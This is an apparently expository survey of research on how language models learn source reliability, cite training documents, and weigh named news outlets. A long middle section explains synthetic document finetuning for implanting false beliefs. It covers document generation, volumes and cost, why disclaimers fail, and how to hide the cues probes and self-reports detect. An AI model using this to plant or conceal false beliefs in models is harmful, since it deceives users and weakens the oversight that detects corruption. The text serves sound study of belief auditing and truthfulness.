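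The effect also depended on word order, mostly vanishing unless the name came last in the definition. Language models that learn "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A" (the reversal curse), so a model that has read "Cleopatra xyz" may not recall Cleopatra when it sees "xyz". Real documents can put a name anywhere in a sentence, though they may also repeat the fact in several orders.

Among Pythia models, the effect first became noticeable at one billion parameters. It also appeared in Llama 2 7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and on a second dataset about films, books and other creative works. Results for T5-3B, which has a different design, were mixed.

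The effect can appear without pretraining. A small model trained from scratch on a puzzle about lists of numbers showed a weak version of it, and an image classifier showed a much clearer one, provided it had at least 50 aliases to learn from. When the researchers gave the number-puzzle model many more questions about each alias, it could answer almost perfectly without the definitions, and reliable definitions stopped making a difference. A model may learn to use a source only when it can't easily get the same information elsewhere.

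### Two invented news outlets

*Taken out of context* (2023) describes a similar experiment with GPT-3, a model more than 60 times the size of Pythia-2.8B. Two fictional outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, gave conflicting descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. For 40 of them, the training data also included unattributed descriptions, each of which agreed with one outlet. The researchers then asked the model about the other 20.

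| Share of unattributed descriptions that agreed with TechNews | Share of answers that agreed with TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

In the third row, GPT-3 came close to always siding with TechNews, the more reliable outlet, which would make its answers right 75% of the time. If it had merely reproduced the proportions in its training data, it would have sided with TechNews 75% of the time and been right with a probability of $0.75^2 + 0.25^2$, or about 63%.

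These results are much stronger than those for Pythia, but here the sources contradicted each other directly, the model learned everything in one stage, and the source names had meanings. The 60% in the last row may be chance, or the model may slightly prefer a technology outlet on a question about technology. Random tags avoid this ambiguity. GPT-3 also only had to recall a description. Early tests of whether a model would behave the way the more reliable outlet described were inconclusive. If a belief is something a model both asserts and acts on, the experiment shows only that the model asserts it.

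*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) interprets both experiments as abduction, or inference to the best explanation. On this view, a source's reliability is a hypothesis that explains why its statements fit the rest of the data.

### Two explanations

Krasheninnikov and colleagues propose two mechanisms, which could both be at work. One concerns gradients. The gradient of a training example is a list of numbers, one for each parameter, showing how the model's penalty on that example would change if the parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters a small step $\eta$ in the opposite direction. If $g_D$ is the gradient for a definition and $g_Q$ the gradient for a question about the same alias, a step on the definition changes the penalty on the question by about

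$$-\eta \, g_D \cdot g_Q = -\eta \, \|g_D\| \, \|g_Q\| \cos\phi,$$

where $\phi$ is the angle between the two gradients. If they point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, it makes almost no difference.

The researchers measured the cosine for people from the second stage before the model had trained on them, and it was higher for definitions with the reliable tag. The gradients for these definitions also appeared to be longer, which would add to the effect according to the formula.

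This evidence supports the account but nearly restates the result, because aligned gradients are what make a definition improve an answer. It doesn't explain why the first stage aligns them. The researchers suggest that training on small random batches of examples favours parameters for which different batches produce similar updates. As this theory predicts, larger batches weakened the effect, and it almost disappeared when each step used nearly all the data. But larger batches also made the model worse at everything else, so the test is inconclusive.

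The other mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions slightly differently depending on which of the two tags they have, then learn to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers a question. It would store new definitions the same way as old ones with the same tag, so it would retrieve only the reliable ones among those too.

To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict which tag had introduced the alias, using the model's internal numbers as it read a question. With the standard word order, the classifier couldn't identify the tag or even tell whether the alias had been defined. It succeeded when the alias came before the tag. The effect occurs with both orders, so the model probably doesn't need to recall the tag when answering, though a more complex classifier might still find a trace of it. In a July 2024 summary with the same title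 as the paper, Dmitrii Krasheninnikov calls the retrieval hypothesis "wrong / incomplete as stated".

The researchers find it helpful to say the model learned that one tag means "is" and the other "isn't", but this description wouldn't have let them predict the result. Knowing what a tag means would help a model interpret a definition in its prompt, but it doesn't explain why the tag should affect how much training on that definition changes the model's later answers.

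### Training with web addresses

Pretraining normally presents documents without their web addresses, which makes it harder for a model to connect claims with their sources. Some researchers have trained models with the addresses included.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) shows why this might help. A model was trained on biographies of invented people. One-eighth of the text was useful biographies, covering people who each appeared 100 times, and the other seven-eighths was junk, covering 100 million people who rarely appeared more than once. The junk reduced the useful knowledge the model stored per parameter by a factor of up to 20, even though the useful biographies appeared as often as they did without it. When every useful biography began with a special marker, the reduction was only a factor of two, and it disappeared when those biographies appeared 300 times instead of 100.

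Nobody told the model what the marker meant. But "useful" text was text that was frequently repeated, whether or not it was true. The junk biographies were no less accurate than the others, and a website that repeated the same falsehoods often enough would have counted as useful. Junk that consisted of a few facts repeated many times did not stop the model from learning other facts.

In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) trained models on real web pages. They put each page's domain name before its text for the first 90% of pretraining and left it out for the last 10%, so that the model would also work without it. A model with 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7% on ten tests after 160 billion tokens. A standard model averaged 55.7% after the same amount of text and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. The method also helped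 at other sizes up to 8 billion parameters, though the researchers had the resources to run each experiment only once.

The gain isn't clearly due to greater truthfulness. The score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2% to 38.5%, but the standard model trained on more text reached 37.8%. The labels made almost no difference on the exam questions in MMLU.

The model did learn what to expect from particular sites. With no examples in the prompt, it answered 54.7% of common-sense questions correctly. Adding 4chan's address to the prompt lowered this to 53.6%, and adding the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, raised it to 60.9%. An address in the prompt probably works like the writing style in the TruthfulQA section, by changing which kind of writer the model imitates. Implicit meta-learning instead affects what the model learns from a document and later uses when no label is present.

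After scrambling the addresses into meaningless codes, Gao and colleagues concluded that the labels work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A model can learn what these codes signify only from the documents that carry them, as with Krasheninnikov and colleagues' random tags.

Later work narrowed down which labels help. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) found that a model given full web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to reach the performance that normally took 100 billion, while quality scores and broad topic labels did not noticeably speed up training. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports the same saving, but attributes it to fine-grained labels in general. Combining two helpful kinds of label brought no lasting benefit. A coarse quality score for a page therefore seems less useful to a model than a precise label that lets it learn for itself.

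Labels can also do harm. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found in experiments with artificial languages that labels can make a model worse at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short passage. Gao and colleagues also saw a model do worse when they attached addresses throughout pretraining and then tested it without them. It scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions, compared with 42.7% for a standard model. A model that relies on labels to tell what kind of document it is reading would be poorly prepared to judge an unattributed claim in a user's message.

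### Remembering where a fact came from

A model that could name the document behind an answer would let users judge the source. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), researchers gave every pretraining document an identifier, then trained the model to answer questions and cite the right identifier. They used only some of the documents in the citation training, then tested whether the model could cite the others.

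*Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of teaching a model to cite its training documents without searching when it answers. Making citation an explicit training task improved two measures of citation accuracy by up to 32 percentage points over passive methods. Training the model to link documents to identifiers and identifiers to documents worked better than training either direction alone, as the reversal curse would suggest. Simply attaching a label to a document therefore helps a model report that label much less than explicit training does, and a model might be influenced by a source it can't name. A model can also correctly cite a document that is false.

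Models keep some record of how they learned things. *Fresh in memory* (2025) trained a model in six stages and found that its average internal activations for material from each stage lay along a straight line, in the order of training. The model could also use this information directly. In principle, this might help a model prefer a newer figure to an outdated one, though a model may not read documents in the order they were written.

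### From random tags to real sources

Nobody appears to have shown implicit meta-learning of reliability in the ordinary pretraining of a large model yet. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that they used only toy datasets. The experiments with web addresses used real text, but they measured general performance, not whether a model believes a claim more because of the site it came from. In ordinary pretraining, the model would usually also have to recognise the source from its style and content. Researchers could test for such learning directly by inserting invented facts into training pages from reliable and unreliable sites, then asking the model about those facts without mentioning the sites. Khan et al. (2026) found in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* that models prefer some named sources to others, and they call for research into how pretraining and later training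 produce these preferences.

Even if the effect occurs at scale, it may not favour the truth. The model learned to trust the reliable tag because text with that tag agreed with the question-and-answer pairs, and it would have done so even if those pairs had been false. If 70% of documents on a subject repeat a myth, a site that always repeats it agrees with 70% of them and looks more reliable than a site that always rejects it, which agrees with 30%. The model could still rate the accurate site as more reliable if it also considered that site's record on other subjects, where most documents are right.

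Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings could gain credibility in this way, because so much other text seems to confirm them. Someone could also plant false documents that support one another, although a model might learn to discount text that looks machine-made.

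## False facts implanted by training, and whether a model can find them

Training a language model on documents that support one another is an effective way to give it a false belief. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) had one model write tens of thousands of such documents and trained another on them. Before the training, the second model rated the documents on most subjects as very likely machine-made, but training on them still changed what it asserted and how it acted.

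### Forty thousand documents for each claim

The method, synthetic document finetuning, is further training on machine-written documents that all treat a chosen claim as true. One claim was that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. For each claim, the researchers started with several paragraphs describing a world in which it is true, including background, supporting evidence and consequences. A model then listed kinds of documents, such as news articles and textbooks, proposed ideas for each kind, and wrote and revised the documents.

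Slocum and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta that had already gone through post-training, on 24 claims, normally one at a time. For each claim, they mixed 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each with as many ordinary web pages. The documents cost roughly $80 per claim.

| Kind of claim | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | 5 | The US dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days |
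| Event before the data ends | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion protections from the state constitution in 2022 |
| Subtle technical falsehood | 5 | Roman concrete absorbs methane from the air and repairs itself |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | 9 | Gravity weakens with the cube of distance, not the square |

Acceptance typically appeared somewhere between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, though claims against basic knowledge benefited from more.

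The researchers compared this training with two methods that take less computation. In the first, Claude wrote 20 sets of instructions meant to convince the model of the claim, and the researchers put the most persuasive set in the prompt. In the second, they directly edited the parameters that seem to store a particular fact, changing "350°F" to "450°F", for example, without any training on documents.

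### How deep the beliefs went

Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted claim behaves like something the model learned in pretraining. A model that holds a belief should use it even when nobody mentions it, so they asked the cake model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Another model judged whether each response fit the false claim or the true one, and the researchers excluded unclear responses.

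The trained models often used their implanted claims in practical tasks, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. The claims also affected reasoning several steps away. For example, belief in inverse-cube gravity changed a model's estimate of the chance of finding planets around other stars. Although the training documents were all in English, the models gave the same false answers in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Models trained on paraphrases of a single description, rather than varied documents, answered direct questions in line with the claim but applied it much less in indirect tasks.

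Prompting also did well on these tests, while direct editing mostly failed, often changing one consequence of a fact and leaving the rest alone.

Implanted claims don't always change a model's behaviour. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The training shifted the sentiment of their answers on those subjects but not what they did in practical tasks. This may be because attitudes to factory farming have less bearing on a practical task than an oven temperature has on code for an oven.

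In one test, a second model argued against the false claim for four turns. The prompted models often gave in, but the trained models usually kept defending it and sometimes tried to persuade the second model. One trained model insisted that Kansas voters had passed the amendment by 52% to 48%, when in fact 59% had voted against it. When its opponent called the story inconsistent, the model attributed the result to high turnout in rural counties, a detail from the synthetic account.

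A model trained on a false claim could be only pretending to believe it. To test this, the researchers told a model without that training to pretend the claim was true, then put both models in situations where a false answer would do real harm. The model told to pretend gave up subtle falsehoods and false claims about past events much more readily than the trained one.

Longer reasoning made almost no difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, and had it think for up to about 1,200 tokens while looking for contradictions. The model switched between the false claim and the truth while reasoning in at most 10% of cases. When it did, it usually switched to the truth if the claim contradicted basic knowledge, but to the falsehood if the claim was more plausible.

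In several model families, ranging from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models accepted the false claims at least as firmly as smaller ones. All the models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may accept such claims less readily.

### Warnings that barely helped

The most direct warning told the model in the prompt that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense and first principles. Acceptance of the false information fell only slightly in the trained models but substantially in the prompted ones.

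A careful reasoner might not have changed much either, because the warning didn't identify the false belief. If a model has 10,000 equally secure beliefs and learns that one is false, its confidence in each should fall by only a hundredth of a percentage point. But the warning came with a question, which gave the model good reason to suspect its answer to that question in particular.

More specific warnings during training had little effect too. In one version, every document opened with a sentence stating that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. In another, the opening also summarised the story and identified the untrue parts. Both versions weakened belief only in claims that contradicted basic knowledge. When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the model easily recognised from the disclaimers that the documents were false. Training apparently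 didn't use that ability. It rewards predicting the next words, and the words after a disclaimer are the same whether or not the disclaimer is true.

Framing did work when the researchers replaced the documents with synthetic conversations that each began with an instruction to pretend a stated falsehood was true. When they later removed the instruction, the model no longer asserted the falsehood. They suggest the training changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction worked less well at the top of documents.

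The model accepted the false facts about as readily whether the documents cited famous experts and institutions, invented ones or none at all. This contrasts with the experiments on random reliability tags, but in those the model had repeatedly seen text with one tag contradict other training data, whereas no source in these documents had a record of being wrong.

Models did not consistently hold false claims that contradicted basic knowledge. The model trained on inverse-cube gravity used the false law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. If a belief is something a model asserts and acts on consistently, this model only partly believed the law. How firmly training implanted a claim depended strongly on how probable the model had found it beforehand. The probability that the model gave to the false option in multiple-choice questions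 before this training explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The same model's ratings of each claim's plausibility from 1 to 10 predicted this variation much less well.

### Asking a model what it was taught

The researchers also told models that they had recently been trained on false information and asked them to identify it. After a basic version of the training, without the added web pages, models sometimes named the right subject, but they did so about as often when told that the information was true. The models were picking up on how prominent training had made the subject.

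The full method used the web pages and began each synthetic document with a fixed tag, which gave the model a cue for when to bring the subject up. With both measures, models rarely identified the claim in a single answer, although they did better when a second model questioned them over several turns.

When the researchers asked models the simpler question of whether they had any surprising or unconventional beliefs, the answers often included the implanted claim. The synthetic documents used words such as "unexpected" far more often than ordinary web pages do, so the models had probably learned to associate the claim with surprise. Someone could remove this clue by using such words less often in the documents.

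### Probes for truth

Even if a model can't report which of its beliefs are false, its activations might still contain that information. Activations are the lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token the model reads. A probe is a small program that learns to predict some property of the text from these numbers. A linear probe uses only a weighted sum of them, so if one works, the property corresponds to a direction in the space of activations.

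Most probes learn from statements that people have labelled true or false. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without labels, since people can't label what they don't know. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one answering yes and the other no. A truth probe should give the pair probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$ that add up to 1, and it should be confident about one of them. Burns and colleagues therefore searched for the probe with the smallest average value of

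$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$. The second term raises the score of a probe that always outputs 0.5 from a perfect 0 to 0.25. The researchers also subtracted the average activations of all yes-statements from the activations of each one, and did the same for the no-statements, so that the probe couldn't simply detect the last word.

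Over ten datasets and five models, the probe was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues then put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt to induce more wrong answers. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of one, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. The probe's accuracy on that model didn't fall. This is the best evidence in the study that activations can contain a correct answer when the output is wrong, though it comes from a single model.

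The method doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true", because a probe that labels every statement the wrong way round is just as consistent across its pairs. Burns and colleagues scored the method by whichever labelling was more accurate, though they point out that conjunctions could in principle be used to identify the right one. "A and B" is false if one half is true and the other false, so the end where such sentences fall should be the false one.

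*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), by Farquhar, Varma and others, makes the more serious objection that arbitrary features of a model's activations can satisfy a consistency test as well as truth can. If $h$ is any rule that gives every question a 1 or a 0, and $p^+ = h$ and $p^- = 1-h$, then the first term of the formula is $(h + 1 - h - 1)^2 = 0$. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always zero. The rule might be "what a superstitious writer would answer", which passes the test perfectly because a writer who says yes to a question won't also say no. A linear probe can find only what the activations encode, but the experiment with invented equations in the section on TruthfulQA suggests that models can encode false answers alongside true ones.

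Labels don't remove the problem completely. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann showed in 2023 that some earlier probes, trained with labels, failed on statements containing the word "not". In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark investigated why. A probe trained on sentences such as "The city of Paris is in France" may learn that Paris and France are closely associated rather than that the sentence is true.

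Suppose the activations record two features, truth ($t$) and close association ($a$), each of them +1 or −1. On plain sentences about cities, $a$ and $t$ always agree, so a probe that has learned only $a$ looks perfect. On "The city of Paris is not in France", $a$ is +1 and $t$ is −1, and that probe gets every such sentence wrong. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated sentences separates the two features. Marks and Tegmark's simplest probe uses the direction

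$$\theta = \mu^+ - \mu^-,$$

where $\mu^+$ is the average activation for true statements and $\mu^-$ the average for false ones. In the example, $a$ now averages zero in both groups and cancels out, while $t$ differs by 2.

Marks and Tegmark studied how language models represent simple, uncontroversial statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. The representations of true and false statements separated clearly within each set, but the direction from false to true didn't always match between sets. In a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, the direction for "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for "x is smaller than y". In the 70-billion-parameter version, both sets shared a direction, which suggests that larger models have a more general representation of truth.

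The probe measured more than how probable the text was. For negated sentences about Spanish words, probability and truth had a correlation of −0.89, because a model still tends to give "France" a high probability after "The city of Paris is not in". The researchers could also make the model treat false statements as true, and true ones as false, by changing its activations. The model evidently uses the direction the probe found when it classifies a statement as true or false.

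More recent work suggests that probes can distinguish a model's right answers from its wrong ones better than the model's own reports can, at least on familiar material. *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?* (Agolli, 2026) cites a comparison by Orgad and colleagues in which a probe did this for one model with an AUROC of 0.85, compared with 0.74 for asking the model whether its answer was true. The same probes transferred poorly from one dataset to another. Role-play also makes probe results harder to interpret. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) reports that giving a model a persona shifts its internal representation of truth only partway towards the persona's views.

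### When a falsehood reads as true

For their third test of belief depth, Slocum and colleagues trained a truth probe on 200 ordinary statements and then applied it to the implanted claims. For most claims, except the most implausible, the probe classified the false version as true and the true version as false.

This result suggests that a probe trained to detect truth may instead detect what the model accepts, an ambiguity like the one between truth and association. The model already gets the ordinary statements used to train a probe right, so a probe that detects acceptance and one that detects truth would perform identically on them. An implanted falsehood separates the two because the model accepts it although it is false, and the probe classified it as true. A truth probe can therefore help to catch a model saying something it doesn't accept, but not one repeating a falsehood it does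 accept.

The probe also classified most claims supplied in a prompt as true, but the prompted models often abandoned those claims when challenged, so even acceptance in this sense can be shallow. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, trained a model to accept whatever fact its prompt supplied, which largely removed the internal signs that it regarded false ones as false. The model still gave up those facts under pressure more often than models trained on documents about a single fact.

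A stricter probe found more of the falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in one copy of Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had not trained it on. They trained the probe on labeled true and false statements from 59 of the 60 subjects at a time and tested it on the one left out. It identified most of the implanted falsehoods, but missed all five about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. No probe of this kind could distinguish those claims from genuine knowledge.

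Including true implanted claims was sensible, because otherwise the probe could have succeeded just by detecting synthetic training. But the direction the probe found partly reflected how surprising a statement seemed and whether it resembled a hypothetical scenario. Slocum and colleagues suspect that the surprised tone of the synthetic documents made some claims easier to detect. They caution that a model may represent a claim differently from other truths without disbelieving it.

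### Checking beliefs with beliefs

The stricter probe also depended on people who knew which claims were false. A model auditing itself would have no list of false claims, so it would have to label the examples using the same beliefs it was checking.

Philosophers know this problem from the study of human faculties, and William Alston named it epistemic circularity in a 1986 article. Suppose someone tries to show that their eyesight is reliable by keeping a record of what they saw and whether it was there. On Monday they saw a cup on the table, and there was a cup on the table. They checked each entry by looking. None of the premises states that their eyesight is reliable, so the argument doesn't assume its conclusion in the ordinary way, but they have to rely on their eyesight to accept the premises.

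Alston didn't think this made the argument worthless. If sight is in fact reliable, the premises can be justified, and so can the conclusion. But the same argument can be made for any source. A fortune-teller who checks a crystal ball's record by consulting the crystal ball will conclude that it is reliable. The cake model has a similar problem. It can check 450°F against what it knows about crusts, ovens and baking manuals, but the synthetic documents changed that knowledge too.

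Richard Foley, in *Intellectual Trust in Oneself and Others* (2001), accepts that any defence of our most basic faculties has to use them, so inquiry has to start from a degree of trust in oneself that no argument can guarantee. He thinks this trust has limits, since a person's opinions can conflict and reflection can undermine them. He also argues that people who trust themselves have some reason to trust others, because they formed their own opinions largely under other people's influence. This argument applies especially strongly to a language model, which learned nearly everything it knows from other people's text. But it supports a general trust in people and doesn't give the model a way to identify which documents to leave out.

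Keith Lehrer is more optimistic about the circle. In *Self-Trust* (1997), he compares a person's acceptance of their own trustworthiness to the keystone of an arch, which holds the other stones in place and is held in place by them. An implanted claim and its background, evidence and consequences can also support one another, and Slocum and colleagues found that consistency between the documents mattered much more than realism. Lehrer can reply that a belief counts as knowledge only if its justification would survive correcting the person's errors. The cake model's belief would fail this test, but only someone who already knew the errors could correct them.

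A circular check can still be informative, provided that false beliefs sometimes fail it. People discover that they need glasses by using their eyes, when distant signs look blurred. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model is 95% sure of a claim and that 90% of its true beliefs pass a check against its other beliefs. If only 40% of its false beliefs pass, a failed check should reduce its confidence to

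$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.1}{0.95 \times 0.1 + 0.05 \times 0.6} = 0.76.$$

If true and false beliefs both pass the check 90% of the time, the model's confidence stays at 95% whatever the result. The check is likely to be more useful against a false belief like inverse-cube gravity, which conflicts with much else the model knows, than against the plausible events, which conflict with hardly anything. Comparing repeated answers has the same limit, since a claim the model asserts every time looks like knowledge even if it is false.

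### Evidence about one's own reasoning

A warning that a model may have been trained on false facts is what philosophers call higher-order evidence. It gives the model reason to suspect the origin of its beliefs, but it contains no information about cakes. A baking manual does contain such information, so it is first-order evidence.

The philosopher Agolli discusses an AI agent that examines some software and correctly concludes that it has a security flaw. An evaluator with an excellent record then warns that investigations like this one usually go wrong, but doesn't point to any mistake. The warning is misleading, but the agent can't know that. If the agent accepts the warning and still believes its conclusion, it holds a belief that it judges to be unjustified, which is called epistemic akrasia.

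Philosophers disagree about what the agent should give up. Some think the warning destroys the agent's justification, so the agent should drop the conclusion. Michael Titelbaum's view implies that the agent should reject the doubt in this case, because the reasoning was right. Maria Lasonen-Aarnio and others think the agent may be justified in both the conclusion and the doubt.

The main argument for dropping the conclusion is that keeping it seems to allow bootstrapping, which means using a disputed belief to dismiss the evidence against it. An agent could reason that the software has a flaw, so the warning must be misleading, and dismiss every future warning the same way. The Kansas model did something similar when it defended its story with details from the same story.

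Another argument for giving way, a practical one, is that an agent that can't tell good warnings from bad should obey a source that is usually right. Agolli replies that an agent may have useful information that its self-assessment doesn't use. In an invented example, the agent receives 1,000 warnings, of which 900 are accurate. It has an internal signal that is present in 95 of the 100 cases where its reasoning was sound and in 45 of the 900 where it wasn't. Its self-assessment can't use that signal and depends on a separate check. The agent gains one point for keeping a sound conclusion and loses one for keeping an unsound one.

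| Rule after a warning | Sound conclusions kept | Unsound conclusions kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop everything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep everything | 100 | 900 | −800 |
| Keep if the signal is present | 95 | 45 | 50 |
| Keep only if the self-assessment also approves | 38 | 1 | 37 |

Giving the self-assessment a veto lowers the score, even though the self-assessment is right in 920 of the 1,000 cases. The veto changes the outcome only in the 101 cases where the signal favours a conclusion and the self-assessment rejects it, and the self-assessment is wrong in 57 of those. Most of its correct assessments are in cases where the agent would have dropped the conclusion anyway.

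The ranking depends on the penalties. In the 101 disputed cases, keeping the conclusions preserves 57 sound ones and 44 unsound ones, so the veto becomes the better rule once the penalty for an unsound conclusion exceeds about 1.3 times the reward for a sound one. The penalty could easily be that high in medicine or security. Agolli acknowledges that the example rests on assumed weights, and proposes that self-criticism should normally trigger a check instead of a withdrawal. A designer should let it force a withdrawal only with evidence that this improves the agent's judgement in the disputed cases. Rewarding a model whenever its conclusions and self-assessments agree is no substitute, because the model could learn to approve of everything it concludes.

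Some evidence supports this caution. Agolli cites Huang and colleagues (2024), who found that models reviewing their own answers without outside feedback changed right answers to wrong ones more often than wrong ones to right. But nobody has yet measured an internal signal that tracks whether a model's reasoning was sound, or shown that such a signal stays useful after a warning.

Such a signal would also do little to help a model find implanted false beliefs. In Agolli's sense, reasoning is sound if it responds competently to the information it starts from, even when that information is false. A model that correctly works out a bakery's maintenance costs from the false baking temperature of 450°F is reasoning soundly, so the signal would count in favour of keeping the result.

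Outside evidence had a much larger effect than any amount of self-scrutiny. Slocum and colleagues had models look up the disputed subject with a simulated search tool. When the results gave a detailed and authoritative account of the truth, models with implanted beliefs gave them up far more often. But when the results supported the false claim, the original model, which knew the truth, began asserting the falsehood about as readily for most kinds of claim.

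## How models weigh named sources

In the experiments with implanted beliefs, both true and false search results changed models' answers. A model that searches the web therefore needs to account for who is making each claim. By Bayes' rule, a figure from an outlet that is usually right should change the model's answer more than the same figure from an outlet that is often wrong.

In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) tested how models weigh named sources. They asked a model a question with a numerical answer, told it that a named news outlet gave a particular figure, and asked for its updated answer. They ran nearly 670,000 of these trials on 13 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Alibaba.

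The 4,248 questions cover trivia, common sense, past internet searches, American opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. Some, such as one about Angola's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984, are so obscure that a model has probably never seen the answer. The 132 outlets are real news sites, 22 from each of six groups that combine high or low reliability with three levels of popularity. The reliability scores come from a composite of published ratings.

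The researchers produced the outlet's figure by multiplying the correct answer by ⅓, ½, 1, 2 or 3. They matched figures with outlets regardless of reliability, so a highly rated outlet gave a false figure as often as a poorly rated one. This let them measure the effect of the source separately from the effect of the claim.

### New York's counties

One of their examples is the number of counties in New York State, which is 62. Suppose, with invented replies, that a model first answers 50. It then reads that an outlet gives 31, and changes its answer to 45. If $P_1$ and $P_2$ are the two answers, $T$ the truth and $C$ the outlet's claim, the size of the update is

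$$\Delta = |P_1 - P_2| = 5,$$

and the improvement on offer is

$$I = |P_1 - T| - |C - T| = 12 - 31 = -19.$$

The improvement is negative because 31 is further from the truth than 50. A false claim can still have a positive $I$. If the model had started at 20, moving to 31 would have brought it 11 counties closer to the truth.

Ashkinaze and colleagues propose three rules, or axioms, for how a model should behave, and a measure for each. Here, $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of two sets of numbers on a scale from −1 to 1, and $S$ is the outlet's reliability score.

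| Axiom | Name | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Update more for a more reliable source | Source discernment | $\rho(\Delta, S)$ |
| Update more for a claim that brings the answer closer to the truth | Truth discernment | $\rho(\Delta, I)$ |
| Keep a correct answer when a false claim contradicts it | Correct defense | $1 - P(P_2 \neq P_1 \mid P_1 = T,\ C \neq T)$ |

In a survey of 299 American chatbot users, agreement with the axioms ranged from 84% for correct defense to 96% for source discernment. But a model can follow only the first axiom directly, because it doesn't have access to $T$. If it assigns 60% probability to a correct answer and an excellent source contradicts that answer, switching answers may be good reasoning, even though the third measure counts it as a failure. Scores on the second and third measures therefore depend on knowledge as well as judgement.

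The next table illustrates a further complication with truth discernment. It lists all five possible claims for the model that started at 50 and how far the model would move if it simply adopted each one.

| Multiplier | Outlet's figure | Improvement $I$ | Update $\Delta$ if adopted |
|---|---|---|---|
| ⅓ | 20.7 | −29.3 | 29.3 |
| ½ | 31 | −19 | 19 |
| 1 | 62 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 124 | −50 | 74 |
| 3 | 186 | −112 | 136 |

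The model moves further when the claim is worse, so its truth discernment on these five trials is −1, even though it treats every claim alike. A model that always moved a quarter of the way toward the claim would also score −1. So when the first answer is roughly right, a model must somewhat resist wild claims even to score near zero.

### Popularity counts for more than reliability

Source discernment was close to zero in all 13 models, ranging from 0.02 to 0.06. The table shows seven of them. Reliability propensity is the probability that, when two outlets give the same figure for the same question, the model updates more for the more reliable one. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

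| Model | Source discernment | Reliability propensity | Truth discernment | Correct defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.04 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.04 | 0.52 | −0.07 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.04 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.78 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | 0.51 | −0.25 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.16 | 0.56 |

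The outlet's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, though both overall correlations were tiny (0.07 and 0.03). Ashkinaze and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat popularity as a stand-in for trustworthiness.

Reliability propensity gives more convincing evidence than the correlation does that models barely use reliability. The correlation uses $\Delta$, which is defined in each question's own units, so a small change in an answer about the depth of the ocean in feet can outweigh a large change in an answer about a percentage. This could hide a real effect. Propensity compares outlets within a single question and is still only 0.51 or 0.52. Ties pull it towards 0.5, but it would have been higher if the models relied much on reliability.

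The model might also be excused because it had only the user's word for what the outlet reported. The researchers repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini. They either told each model that it had searched the web and verified the outlet's claim, or showed it the claim as a search result. Neither version made a significant difference.

Newer models generally did better on truth discernment and correct defense, as did larger ones, except that Qwen2.5-14B did worse than the 7-billion-parameter version. Source discernment showed no such trend, rising from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o and then falling with GPT-5. Ashkinaze and colleagues suggest that a model can judge whether a figure is plausible by reasoning from other things it knows, but needs specific knowledge of an outlet to judge it. The test included no models newer than GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the latest ones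 may differ.

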